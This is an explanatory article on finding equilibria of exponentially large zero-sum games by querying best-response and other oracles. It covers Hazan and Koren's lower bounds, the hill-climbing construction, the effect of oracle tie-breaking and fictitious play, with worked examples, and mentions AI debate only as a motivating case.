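# Finding equilibria by querying a best-response oracle, and what changes when the oracle is a trained model

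## What does it mean to find an equilibrium by asking for best responses?

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Both players choose an action at the same time, and a table gives the payoff for every pair of actions. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, usually randomised, from which neither player can gain by switching. John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium. If the table fits in memory, a computer can find one by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

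For many games, the payoff table is too large to write down. Suppose two players each submit a message of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, and a judge scores the pair. Each player then has 2^1000 possible actions, a number with 302 digits, and the table has 2^2000 cells. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study games of this sort, where the actions are all the sentences of a certain length, in the hundreds or thousands of bits. Their motivating case is debate, an oversight protocol in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

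An algorithm that cannot read the game's payoff table may still be able to query a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes an opponent's strategy and returns an action that does best against it. It is called an oracle because the algorithm uses its answers without seeing how it produces them, which is why Chen and colleagues find it a natural model of access to an AI system. The hope is to find an equilibrium of an enormous game with a modest number of queries.

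### Payoffs, mixed strategies and exploitability

Let each player have N = 2^n actions, each written as a string of n bits. The row player picks a row i, the column player picks a column j, and the row player pays the column player G(i, j), a number between 0 and 1. The row player therefore wants to minimize G(i, j), while the column player wants to maximize it. The range from 0 to 1 is for convenience, since shifting or rescaling every payoff doesn't change the strategic problem.

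A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If the row player draws from p and the column player draws from q, the expected payoff is

G(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ G(i, j).

Rock-paper-scissors shows why players need to mix. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) assigns the row player a loss of 1 for losing, 0 for winning and 1/2 for a tie. Any fixed choice has a reply that always beats it, but choosing each action with probability 1/3 guarantees an expected loss of exactly 1/2 whatever the opponent does.

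Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that moving second, after seeing the other player's mixed strategy, gives no advantage. The smallest payment the row player can guarantee, min over p of max over q of G(p, q), equals the largest payment the column player can guarantee, max over q of min over p of G(p, q), and this common number is the value of the game. The linear program in Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) computes the value by finding the smallest number λ for which some distribution p satisfies G(p, j) ≤ λ in every column j. It has one constraint per column, so the game of texts requires 2^1000 constraints with 2^1000 coefficients each. Freund and Schapire listed size among the reasons the classical approach can fail.

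Approximate solutions are enough for most purposes. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, call (p, q) an ε-equilibrium if, for every row i and every column j,

G(p, j) − ε ≤ G(p, q) ≤ G(i, q) + ε.

Neither player can then gain more than ε by deviating. A single number for the distance from equilibrium is the exploitability,

maxⱼ G(p, j) − minᵢ G(i, q),

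which is the column player's possible gain plus the row player's possible gain, because the current payoff G(p, q) cancels when one adds the two. It is zero exactly at equilibrium. A pair with exploitability ε is an ε-equilibrium, and an ε-equilibrium has exploitability of at most 2ε.

Conventions differ here by factors of two, so published figures may not be directly comparable. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) distinguishes the sum of the players' gains, often called NashConv, from the largest single gain, which is the smallest ε that makes the pair an ε-equilibrium. *RSD-Poker* (2026) uses "exploitability" for half the sum.

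### A small game, solved by asking

Take a game with three actions a side. The entries are what the row player pays.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **b** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **c** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Now suppose the table is hidden, and a solver can only look up single cells and ask for best responses. It might start by guessing that the row player plays c. The column player's best response is A, which earns 0.7. The row player's best response to A is a, the column player's best response to a is B, and the row player's best response to B is b. The column player's best response to b is A again, so the answers repeat forever in the cycle A, a, B, b.

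None of the four pairs on this loop is close to an equilibrium. The pairs (a, A), (a, B), (b, B) and (b, A) have exploitability 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Cycling also happens when people train game-playing systems. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that training a system against its own latest version works in transitive games, where strategies can be ranked from weak to strong, but can cycle in other games.

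The loop still gave us two useful rows, a and b, and two useful columns, A and B. Four look-ups fill in the payoffs where they cross. Suppose the row player in this two-by-two game puts weight w on a and the rest on b. The column player then gets 0.2w + 0.6(1 − w) from A and 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) from B. Both equal 0.5 when w = 1/4. The same calculation for the column player's weights gives 1/2 on each of A and B, and again a payoff of 0.5.

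Two more best-response calls show whether this is an equilibrium of the full game. Against one quarter a and three quarters b, the best column earns 0.5 (C would earn 0.35). Against half A and half B, the best row pays 0.5 (c would pay 0.6). The exploitability is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so this is an equilibrium of the full game. The solution took seven best-response calls and four look-ups, and the solver never read the other five cells. The bottom right-hand cell could hold any number without changing the equilibrium. This example follows the double oracle method, which solves a small game, adds the best responses against that solution to the game, and repeats.

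Look-ups alone would have been less efficient. In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2015) proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game with k actions per player takes all k² look-ups in the worst case. They trace this way of studying games, including the use of best-response queries, to a 2009 blog post by Noam Nisan.

The final test works in games of any size. If each of the two strategies puts weight on only a short list of actions, one best-response call per player plus a look-up for each listed action gives the exploitability, even in a game with 2^1000 rows. Checking a proposed equilibrium is therefore easy, and the hard part is finding one to propose. The oracle returns only single actions, so the algorithm has to build the mixture from them itself. At the equilibrium above, for example, A and B tie, so the column player's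 oracle returns one or the other, and you can't tell from either answer that the right weights are a half and a half.

### Why low regret is enough

Fictitious play is an old way to build the mixture. In each round, each player plays a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. *InnateCoder* (2025), a paper on game-playing programs, contrasts this with responding only to the latest policy, and notes that using more policies lets fictitious play cope with games like rock-paper-scissors. Hazan and Koren recount that George Brown proposed the method in 1951 and that Julia Robinson proved in the same year that it converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

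Convergence in the limit is not much comfort if the limit is 2^1000 rounds away. The usual tool for bounding the number of rounds is regret, which measures how much worse a player did over all rounds than the best single action would have done in hindsight. Suppose the players use strategies pₜ and qₜ in rounds t = 1 to T. Their regrets are

row regret = Σₜ G(pₜ, qₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ G(i, qₜ)

column regret = maxⱼ Σₜ G(pₜ, j) − Σₜ G(pₜ, qₜ).

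Add them, and the payoffs the players actually received cancel. Expected payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so the sum over t of G(i, qₜ) is just T times G(i, q̄), where q̄ is the column player's average strategy. The same goes for the row player's average p̄. Dividing by T leaves

(row regret + column regret) / T = maxⱼ G(p̄, j) − minᵢ G(i, q̄).

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the average strategies. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the average strategies have exploitability of at most 2ε and form a 2ε-equilibrium. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, states the relation in this exact form. Because it is an equality, average strategies that are far from equilibrium also imply that at least one player had substantial regret.

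The loop in the small game illustrates this. Over one full turn the payments are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5. The row player faces A half the time and B half the time, so it would have paid 0.5 on average with either a or b and has no regret. The column player would have earned 0.6 by playing B throughout, so its average regret is 0.1. The exploitability of the average strategies (half a and half b, half A and half B) is also 0.1. Averaging helps a little, but the exploitability stays at 0.1 however many times the loop repeats.

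What the row player needs is a rule for choosing strategies that keeps regret low against any opponent. Freund and Schapire use Hedge, an algorithm that keeps a weight on every action and shrinks the weights of actions that do badly. In their scheme only one player has to learn. The other simply plays a best response to the learner's current strategy in each round, and a player who does that never has positive regret, having earned in every round at least as much as any fixed action would have. The exploitability of the averages is then at most the learner's average regret, for which Freund and Schapire prove the bound

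√(2 ln N / T) + (ln N) / T.

With N = 2^1000 and a target error of 0.1, the method needs about 152,000 rounds, which is a manageable number. The best-responding player's average strategy also has a compact description, since it puts weight on at most one new action per round. But the learner has to update 2^1000 weights in each round, which is infeasible.

### What a query costs

Whether a game counts as solvable "with few queries" depends a good deal on what one counts and which queries the algorithm may make. Hazan and Koren define a model with two kinds of oracle. A value oracle takes a row i and a column j and returns G(i, j). A best-response oracle for the row player takes the opponent's mixed strategy q and returns a row that minimises G(i, q). The column player's oracle takes p and returns a column that maximises G(p, j). If several actions are tied for best, the oracle may return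 any of them.

Each call to the oracle counts as one unit of time, which is a generous assumption when the oracle has to search 2^1000 actions. The assumption separates the work of computing best responses from the remaining work of finding an equilibrium, so that the second can be measured alone. In some games, a best response is easy to compute even though there are too many actions to list. For example, if the actions are routes through a network and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its links, the best response is a shortest path, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly.

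The model is stricter about the input, which must list every action in the opponent's mixed strategy with its weight. Because writing the list takes time, an algorithm that runs for a million steps can put at most a million actions into any query, so nearly all of the 2^1000 actions never appear in one. Responding to the whole history remains feasible, because each round adds only one entry if the opponent plays a single action. But the algorithm cannot query the uniform distribution over all texts, even though anyone can sample from it by flipping 1,000 coins. Chen and colleagues do allow such strategies as an algorithm's output, requiring only a procedure that draws a sample in time that grows with n and not with N.

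Many papers on solving games use a much stronger oracle. For example, the oracle in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) takes a mixed strategy for each player and returns the expected payoff of every action against the opponent's strategy.

| Oracle | What the algorithm supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Value | one row and one column | one payoff |
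| Best response | one mixed strategy, as a list | one action, n bits long |
| Matrix-vector | a mixed strategy for each player | 2N expected payoffs |

Algorithms that use matrix-vector queries need very few of them. For a fixed accuracy and players with equally many actions, Tsuchiya's lower bound for deterministic algorithms matches the known upper bound, so the number of queries grows in proportion to log N, that is, to n. But each answer is a list of 2 × 2^1000 numbers, too many to read. Karmarkar and colleagues study how much information an algorithm needs and leave running time to future work. Fearnley and colleagues also put no limit on the computation an algorithm does between queries.

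The number of queries can be a very poor measure of the work required. The clearest example is in *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues, 2023), which shows that if the payoffs come from a known countable set, a single matrix-vector query reveals the entire table. For instance, if every payoff is 0 or 1, the query can weight the opponent's actions in proportion to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each row's expected payoff, rescaled by a known factor and written in binary, then lists the entries of that row. This doesn't bring the game of texts any closer to a solution.

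The number of rounds can mislead in the same way, as the 152,000 rounds of Hedge show. Hazan and Koren therefore measure total running time, counting each oracle call as one step, because total running time is what matters for whether anyone could run the algorithm. It is also an upper bound on the number of best-response queries, since each query takes a step.

On that measure, the value oracle alone is impractical for large games. Any algorithm that uses nothing else needs time of order N even for an approximate equilibrium, which Hazan and Koren describe as folklore. Roughly, this is because one very good action may be anywhere among the N, and each look-up tests a single cell. A best-response oracle finds such an action in one call, but Hazan and Koren show that, for exact oracles and arbitrary games, the total time must still grow as √N rather than just with n, the length of a message.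 For messages of 1,000 bits, √N is 2^500 steps, or about 3 × 10^150, whereas n² would be a million.

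## How many exact best-response queries does an exponentially large game need?

With exact best-response oracles and a value oracle, time of order √N is necessary and sufficient to find an approximate equilibrium of an N-by-N game, up to powers of log N. Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium of any such game, with high probability, in time of order √N/ε². Conversely, for every algorithm, randomised or not, there is a game whose value it cannot estimate to within 1/4 with probability above 2/3 in fewer than about √N steps.

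Since the value oracle alone needs time of order N, adding best responses halves the exponent.

Hazan and Koren prove the same pair of bounds for a single learner. In each round, the learner picks a row, an adversary picks a column, and the learner pays the entry where they cross, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner can bring its average regret down to ε in time of order √N/ε². No algorithm that runs in less than order √N time can guarantee an expected average regret below 1/2.

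### The same oracle is enough for random samples

If the columns are instead independent draws from a fixed distribution, as in statistical learning, the learner needs only one oracle call to find a row whose expected payment is close to the lowest possible. It draws k columns, asks the oracle for the best row against that sample, and plays that row from then on.

A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows why this works. For any one row, the chance that its average payment on the sample differs from its true expected payment by more than ε/2 is at most 2exp(−kε²/2). Adding this up over all N rows, the chance that even one of them is off by that much is at most 2N exp(−kε²/2). This falls below δ once

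k ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

The row that does best on the sample is then within ε of the best row overall. For N = 2^1000, ε = 0.1 and a 1% risk of failure, k is about 140,000.

So with the same oracle, a learner needs time of order √N against an adversary but only about log N with random samples, which Hazan and Koren call an exponential gap. They found it surprising because a long line of work had suggested that anything that can be learned efficiently from a sample can also be learned efficiently online, from examples that arrive one by one in an order someone else chooses. The gap also appears in yes-or-no classification, where they prove the √N bound for a learner who chooses among N classification rules while an adversary supplies the labelled examples.

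### An adversary that stays one step ahead

The lower bound for the single learner rests on a table that one can describe in a few lines. Let N = m², and split the rows into m blocks of m rows each. In every block, pick one good row at random. Call the good rows g₁, g₂, ..., g_m, in increasing order, and number the columns in the same way as the rows. The learner pays

G(i, j) = 0 if i and j are both good and i ≥ j, and G(i, j) = 1 otherwise.

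The adversary plays column g₁ in round 1, g₂ in round 2, and so on up to g_m.

With N = 9, the blocks are 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Suppose the good numbers are 2, 6 and 7. The learner's payments over the three rounds are as follows.

| Row | Round 1 (column 2) | Round 2 (column 6) | Round 3 (column 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any other | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner never pays anything when it plays row 7, so its average regret is its average payment. To avoid paying in round t, it must play the good row of block t or a later block, but by then it has seen only the good numbers of earlier blocks. If it copies the column it has just seen, it pays every time.

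The oracle doesn't help, because it can always answer with a number from the learner's own list of columns. Every row loses 1 against a bad column, so only the good columns on the list affect which row is best. The row for the largest good number on the list loses 0 against all of them, so the oracle can return that number. If the list contains no good numbers, all rows do equally badly and the oracle can return any number on the list. For example, when a learner that has seen 2 and 6 asks about both, the oracle can return 6. Row 7 would be just as good an answer, but the oracle may return either of two tied rows.

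The learner could have worked out the 6 without the oracle. Row i is good exactly when G(i, i) = 0, so a look-up for each number on the list is enough to reproduce the oracle's answer. (In the 2015 preprint, the formula for this oracle returns the smallest good number on the list, which is a slip: row 2 pays 1 against column 6. The revision of January 2016, the year the paper appeared at the STOC conference, has the largest.)

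That leaves the learner searching for good rows by trial and error. Suppose it tries, on average, mᵢ of the m rows in block i. Since the good row is equally likely to be any of them, the chance of finding it in time is at most 2mᵢ/m. Summing over the blocks, the chance of finding any good row in time is at most 2M/m, where M is the average total number of rows tried. An expected average regret below 1/2 requires at least an even chance of avoiding a loss once, so 2M/m must be at least 1/2. M must therefore be at least m/4, or √N/4, which is 2^498 tries for 1,000-bit messages.

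A learner who knew the design could do about this well by searching the last block for g_m, which takes up to √N look-ups, and then playing it forever. Playing for more than m rounds does not avoid the bound, because by then the learner has already used √N steps.

The order of the columns makes this hard. If the same good columns arrived as independent random draws, then after k draws the oracle would return a number at least as large as any good number drawn so far, and the next draw would be larger than all of those with probability at most 1/(k + 1). From round 100 on, the learner would therefore incur a loss with probability at most 1% in each round.

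### A game that is as hard as climbing a hill

This table can't be used to prove that equilibria are hard to find, because the game it defines is easy to solve. The column player picks any bad column and gets 1 whatever the row player does. In the regret problem the adversary is committed to its sequence, whereas a game-solving algorithm controls both players and can use whatever either of them finds. Hazan and Koren therefore use a different construction, based on a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983.

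Aldous's problem, in the form Hazan and Koren use, starts with a function f that gives every string of n bits a whole-number height. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in a single bit, so each string has n neighbours. Only one string, the peak, has no higher neighbour. Repeatedly moving to a higher neighbour therefore always leads to the peak, though the path may be extremely long. The task is to decide whether the peak's height is even or odd while looking up as few heights as possible.

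Aldous proved that this takes exponentially many look-ups, and Scott Aaronson improved the bound in 2006. For any algorithm that makes fewer than about 2^(n/2)/n² look-ups, there is some height function on which it gives the right answer with probability at most 2/3. Aldous's hard functions are random but have short descriptions, so the problem is hard even for height functions that can be written down.

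Hazan and Koren turn the hill into a game in which each player names a string and the player with the higher string wins. The row player's loss is 0 if f(i) ≥ f(j) and 1 otherwise, except when both players name the peak. In that case, the loss is 1/4 if the peak's height is even and 3/4 if it is odd.

With two bits there are four strings. Give 00, 01, 10 and 11 the heights 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
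|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **01** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **11** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to name 11. If only the row player switches, the payment rises from 1/4 to 1, and if only the column player switches, it falls to 0. So the value of the game is 1/4. If the peak's height were 5, only the bottom right-hand cell would change, to 3/4, and the value would also become 3/4. An algorithm that estimates the value with an error below 1/4 can therefore tell whether the peak's height is even or odd.

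A correct oracle can answer every query by checking only the strings in the opponent's mixed strategy and their neighbours, then returning the highest. If the strategy doesn't include the peak, its highest string has a higher neighbour, so the returned string is higher than every string the opponent might play. It therefore wins against all of them, and no response can do better. If the strategy does include the peak, the peak is itself a best response.

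In the small table, the column player's best response to 00 is 10, the highest neighbour of 00. Column 11 also wins against 00, and an oracle that returned 11 would end the search on the first call, but the definition of a best response doesn't require the oracle to return it.

To answer a query, such an oracle needs the heights of the listed strings and their neighbours, at most n + 1 per listed string. An algorithm that estimated the game's value after listing few strings would thus solve Aldous's problem with few look-ups, which is impossible. The algorithm must list at least on the order of 2^(n/2)/n³ strings, or √N/(log N)³. Dividing by the cube of the logarithm hardly matters at this scale, since for 1,000-bit strings it reduces 3 × 10^150 to 3 × 10^141.

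### Steps and calls

Both proofs count the actions that an algorithm writes into its queries, not the queries themselves. In comments on Hazan and Koren, the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich points out that the relevant measure is the total size of the queries, and that it is unclear whether the lower bound holds for the number of queries alone.

These two constructions can't show how many exact queries are needed, because one enormous query would defeat either of them. Suppose the row player in the hill game names all N strings with equal probability. The column player's unique best response is to name the peak, so an exact oracle would have to return it, and one more look-up would give the value of the game. In the regret problem, the best row against all N columns together is g_m, the row that never incurs a loss.

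A realistic algorithm can't make this query only because queries must be written as explicit lists. If the oracle accepted the description "all texts, equally likely", a single call would solve both hard examples. So √N is the amount of work needed to find an equilibrium when queries are explicit lists. How many calls are needed when the lists can be any length remains an open question.

### Guessing and then tracking the leaders

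The height problem has a simple algorithm that nearly matches its lower bound. It looks up the heights of 2^(n/2) random strings and climbs from the highest. On average, about √N of the N = 2^n strings are higher than the best of √N random ones, so the climb takes at most about √N steps. Hazan and Koren note that their algorithm for keeping regret low works similarly.

The algorithm uses leaders. The leader after round t is the action that would have done best over rounds 1 to t, and one best-response query against the history returns it. Always playing the latest leader is a bad strategy, because two actions can alternate in the lead, each doing badly in the round after it takes the lead. The learner then incurs the full loss every round, while playing either action throughout would have incurred about half as much. The regret of this rule grows with the number of leader changes, and the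 leader can change every round.

The problem is easier when the number L of *different* leaders is small. For that case, Hazan and Koren give an algorithm called Leaders, which runs many copies of a Hedge-like rule side by side. Each copy keeps a short list of the most recent leaders, dropping the one that led longest ago whenever a new one arrives. The copies differ in how long their lists are and how quickly they adapt, and another Hedge-like rule chooses among them. The average regret over T rounds is of order √(L/T), ignoring logarithms, and the work per round stays almost constant.

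If there are many leaders, the algorithm also guesses. Before play starts, the learner draws about 2√N ln T actions at random. We rank all the actions by the last round in which each one led, with the final leader first. With probability at least 1 − 1/√T, one of the drawn actions is among the top √N. We call this action x and the last round in which it leads T₀.

Up to round T₀, the learner only has to do about as well as x, because x is the best action over those rounds. A version of Hedge that runs on the random sample does this. After round T₀, only actions ranked above x ever lead. There are fewer than √N of those, so Leaders can keep up with them. The learner doesn't know x or T₀, so it runs both methods throughout and chooses between them with a third copy of Hedge, modified so that a method with a bad start can recover.

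The total regret over T rounds is about N^(1/4)√T, again ignoring logarithms. Each method chooses among about √N candidates but has time to check only a few of their payoffs per round. With K candidates, the regret of a learner that samples payoffs this way grows as √(KT), so setting K = √N gives N^(1/4)√T. Ordinary Hedge reads all K payoffs in every round, and its regret grows only as √(T ln K).

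Dividing by T gives an average regret of N^(1/4)/√T, which falls to ε after about √N/ε² rounds. Each round takes almost constant time, so the total running time is of the same order.

To solve a game, both players run this algorithm against each other. In every round, each player queries the oracle once for the best response to everything the opponent has played so far. Their average strategies then form an ε-equilibrium with high probability, by the link between regret and exploitability. This also works if only one player runs the algorithm and the other uses fictitious play.

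The regret bound assumes an adversary that fixes its moves in advance, but in a game the opponent reacts. Hazan and Koren deal with this by drawing the action to play and the action used for updating independently, so that the learner's past draws influence its future behaviour only through the opponent's replies.

This is more a result about growth rates than a practical method. With the constants in the proof, a target of 0.1 and a 1% risk of failure, a game with 60-bit messages takes about 1.8 × 10^19 rounds, which is more than fifteen times the number of possible messages.

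### Short solutions exist

Large two-player games have approximate equilibria that are simple to write down, so the complexity of describing an approximate equilibrium isn't what makes these games hard. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies* (2003) that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of strategies whose length grows only with log N.

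In a zero-sum game, the proof starts with any exact equilibrium and k actions drawn at random from the column player's strategy. Against any particular row, the average payoff of these k actions is more than ε below its expected value with probability at most exp(−2kε²). There are N rows, so if N exp(−2kε²) is less than 1, which holds when k exceeds ln N/(2ε²), some list of k actions falls short by at most ε against every row. The same argument gives a list for the row player, and together the two lists have exploitability of at most 2ε.

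For 1,000-bit messages and exploitability of 0.1, each list needs about 139,000 messages, or about 17 megabytes. But the proof draws the list from an equilibrium that nobody has found yet.

In the hill game, the solution is even shorter, because each player's equilibrium strategy is a single string. Given the right string, two oracle calls and one or two look-ups would confirm that neither player can gain by deviating. So the difficulty doesn't come from mixing or from the weights players must put on their actions.

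The lower bound already applies at an error of 1/4, so the difficulty doesn't come from requiring high precision either. Even unlimited computation between queries would not lower the bound, because the proofs count only the actions that an algorithm names.

### Few queries are enough if the answers are long

The last possible explanation is the number of rounds. With matrix-vector queries, which return the expected payoff of every action, a small number of rounds is enough even in an enormous game. Two groups of researchers recently determined that number almost exactly.

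According to Karmarkar and colleagues, multiplicative weights needs about 1/ε² matrix-vector queries, and Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror prox method reduced this to about 1/ε in 2004. Nobody improved on that for twenty years, until the group's 2025 algorithm lowered the exponent on 1/ε to 8/9. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) then lowered it to 2/3.

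Deterministic algorithms can improve on that rate by at most logarithmic factors. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2024) first gave a lower bound with exponent 2/5, and its February 2026 version raised the exponent to 2/3, matching the algorithm's. The last column below shows each rate at ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Type of bound | Rate | At ε = 0.001 |
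|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | enough | ε^(−2) | 1,000,000 |
| Mirror prox, 2004 | enough | ε^(−1) | 1,000 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | enough | ε^(−8/9) | 464 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | enough | ε^(−2/3) | 100 |
| Kornowski and Shamir, earlier version | necessary | ε^(−2/5) | 16 |
| Kornowski and Shamir, 2026 version | necessary | ε^(−2/3) | 100 |

The size of the game affects these rates only through the logarithmic factors. To prove the lower bound, Kornowski and Shamir build the table while the algorithm runs. After each query, they add a piece orthogonal to every strategy the algorithm has queried, so the earlier answers stay correct. After T queries, the finished game is worth about 1/T^(3/2) to one player, but the strategy the algorithm has found for that player guarantees nothing above zero. Setting 1/T^(3/2) equal to ε gives T = ε^(−2/3).

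Tsuchiya's log N lower bound for a fixed accuracy uses tables of a similar form. Each round can keep only about half of the remaining candidate actions in play, so the construction lasts about log₂ N rounds. This gives a lower bound of (log₂ N)/48 queries. For 1,000-bit messages and payoffs between 0 and 1, a deterministic algorithm therefore needs at least 21 matrix-vector queries to reduce exploitability to 1/12.

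Both proofs apply only to deterministic algorithms, because the person building the table has to know which query the algorithm will make next. *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* (2026) addresses the randomised case.

Comparing 21 or 100 queries with 2^500 steps is misleading because it ignores the work of answering each query. Each player's half of an answer has N entries, and once N is large, just writing them down takes longer than Hazan and Koren's algorithm needs for the whole game.

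Kornowski and Shamir define an oracle that helps explain the difference. Given one player's strategy, it returns the opponent's best response and the payoff of that response against each of the first player's actions. Hedge needs these payoffs to update its weights, so with this oracle the number of queries would again grow only with log N.

An ordinary best-response oracle returns only the name of an action. To find out how its own N actions fare against that action, the learner has to look up each payoff separately. If the payoff table has no pattern, the learner can't infer the remaining payoffs from those it has already seen.

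Knowing that nearby actions have similar payoffs isn't enough to rule out an exponential search. Hazan and Koren derive from their theorem that online optimisation over a d-dimensional space can take time exponential in d, even with an oracle for the offline problem and a payoff function that is Lipschitz, meaning its rate of change is bounded. Choosing routes through a network is different, because a learner can store a short list of link costs that determines the payoff of every route, however many routes there are.

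## Does it matter which of several best responses the oracle returns?

Both of Hazan and Koren's hard constructions use the oracle's freedom to choose among tied best responses by having it return one that the algorithm could have found on its own. The way an oracle chooses among ties is its selection rule. In the hill game, a different selection rule reduces an exponentially long search to about 139 calls for 200-bit strings, even though the payoffs stay the same and every answer is still an exact best response.

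### Climbing with random best responses

A simple solver for the hill game starts with any string, queries the oracle for a best response by the column player, and repeats this with each answer. Any higher string wins, and a win has a payoff of 1 whatever the margin, so if m strings are higher than the current one, all m are tied for best.

Hazan and Koren's oracle returns the current string's highest neighbour, which the solver could find with about n look-ups. Suppose instead that the oracle picks one of the m higher strings uniformly at random. If no two strings have the same height, the number of strings still above the solver after the call is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m − 1. The expected number of calls needed to reach the peak, C(m), then satisfies

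C(m) = 1 + [C(0) + C(1) + ... + C(m − 1)] / m, with C(0) = 0.

Multiplying by m and subtracting the same equation for m − 1 leaves C(m) = C(m − 1) + 1/m, so

C(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m ≈ ln m + 0.58.

A solver that starts at the lowest string needs 1.83 calls on average when there are four strings, about 139 (give or take a dozen) when there are 2^200, and about 694 when there are 2^1000. If some strings have the same height, the solver needs fewer calls.

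The only best response to the peak is the peak itself, so the solver can detect when it has reached the peak. One look-up then gives the value of the game.

| Which higher string the oracle returns | Strings the solver must name, for 200-bit strings |
|---|---|
| The highest neighbour | on the order of 10^23 or more |
| The middle one, ranked by height | 200 |
| One at random | about 139 |
| The peak | 1 |

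The first row is Hazan and Koren's lower bound, 2^(n/2)/n³, with its constant omitted. The other rows are calculations for this one game, not published theorems. Always returning the middle string is slower than choosing at random, because a random choice sometimes jumps almost to the top.

Random answers help because the solver couldn't have produced them itself. When a thousand strings remain above the current one, finding one by guessing takes about 2^190 look-ups, but the oracle returns one in a single call. The lower-bound proof therefore doesn't apply, because it relies on replacing each oracle call with a few height look-ups near the listed strings.

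Randomness alone would not make the search fast. If the oracle chose at random among the higher *neighbours*, the solver could look up the same neighbours and make the random choice itself. Hazan and Koren's bound covers randomized algorithms, so the search would still take exponentially long.

### Taking the ties away

The other hard construction is also no longer hard when ties are broken at random. In that table, an adversary plays the √N good columns in increasing order, and the learner incurs a loss of 1 unless it plays a good row whose number is at least as large as the column's.

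After the first round, the learner can ask the oracle for the best row against the one column it has seen. Every good row has a payoff of 0 against that column, so an oracle that breaks ties at random returns a random good row. Its payoff stays 0 until the adversary's columns pass it. With 1,000-bit actions there are 2^500 good rows, and the chance that the columns pass a random one within a billion rounds is below 10^(−141), so one oracle call is enough.

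A small change to the payoffs makes the problem hard again. Pick a small number δ and let the learner pay

G(i, j) = δ(i − j)/N if i and j are both good and i ≥ j, and G(i, j) = 1 otherwise.

Where the learner's loss used to be zero, it now increases slightly the further the learner's row is above the adversary's column. With nine rows, good numbers 2, 6 and 7, and δ = 0.09, the losses are as follows.

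| Row | Column 2 | Column 6 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| any other | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the learner has seen columns 2 and 6 and asks for the best row against an equal mix of them. In the old table, rows 6 and 7 tied. Now row 6 averages 0.02 and row 7 averages 0.03, so the oracle has to return row 6, which the learner has already seen.

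The same thing happens for any list of columns that includes a good one. Take a good row i that is not on the list. If the list has good numbers below i, let s be the largest of them. Rows i and s avoid the full loss against exactly the same listed columns, but row i's loss is δ(i − s)/N higher on each of them, so s is better. If the list has no good number below i, row i has a loss of 1 against every listed column, as every bad row does, so any good row on the list is better. The best response is therefore always on the list.

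Two kinds of tie remain, and neither helps the learner. Two rows on the list can tie at certain exact weights, but the learner already has both. If the list contains no good column, all N rows tie, and the learner could have picked a random row without the oracle.

The learner can again replace every oracle call with look-ups among the rows it has listed, and Hazan and Koren's counting argument still applies. The best row now loses up to δ per round, so the regret threshold changes slightly. The learner must try at least √N/4 rows to bring its expected average regret below 1/2 − δ.

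It does help here if the oracle picks at random among *nearly* best responses, meaning all rows within δ of the best. Against the first column, every good row has a payoff of at most δ, so the oracle returns a random good row and one call is again enough.

This too is a calculation of regret on one table, which is still easy to solve as a game. The same change doesn't carry over directly to the hill game. If winning by a wide margin gave a slightly lower payoff there, the best response would be the lowest string that still wins. That string could be anywhere, so the solver could no longer find it by checking neighbours, and the proof would fail. Whether exact equilibrium search stays hard in games without ties is a separate question.

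### Fictitious play with and without ties

In fictitious play, each player plays a best response to the opponent's average past play. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that in zero-sum games its exploitability after t rounds falls at the rate 1/√t. Robinson's convergence proof guarantees only a rate of t^(−1/(2N − 2)) when each player has N actions, which is far slower for large N.

The first counterexample, in Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), depended on ties. In its game, both players name a number from 1 to N, and one of them wins if the numbers match. If an adversary chooses among tied best responses, exploitability can fall as slowly as t^(−1/N), where t is the number of rounds. Daskalakis and Pan built the slow sequence of moves for each N around the one for N − 1, starting from two numbers. Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability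 of 0.1 with ten numbers would take 10^10 rounds.

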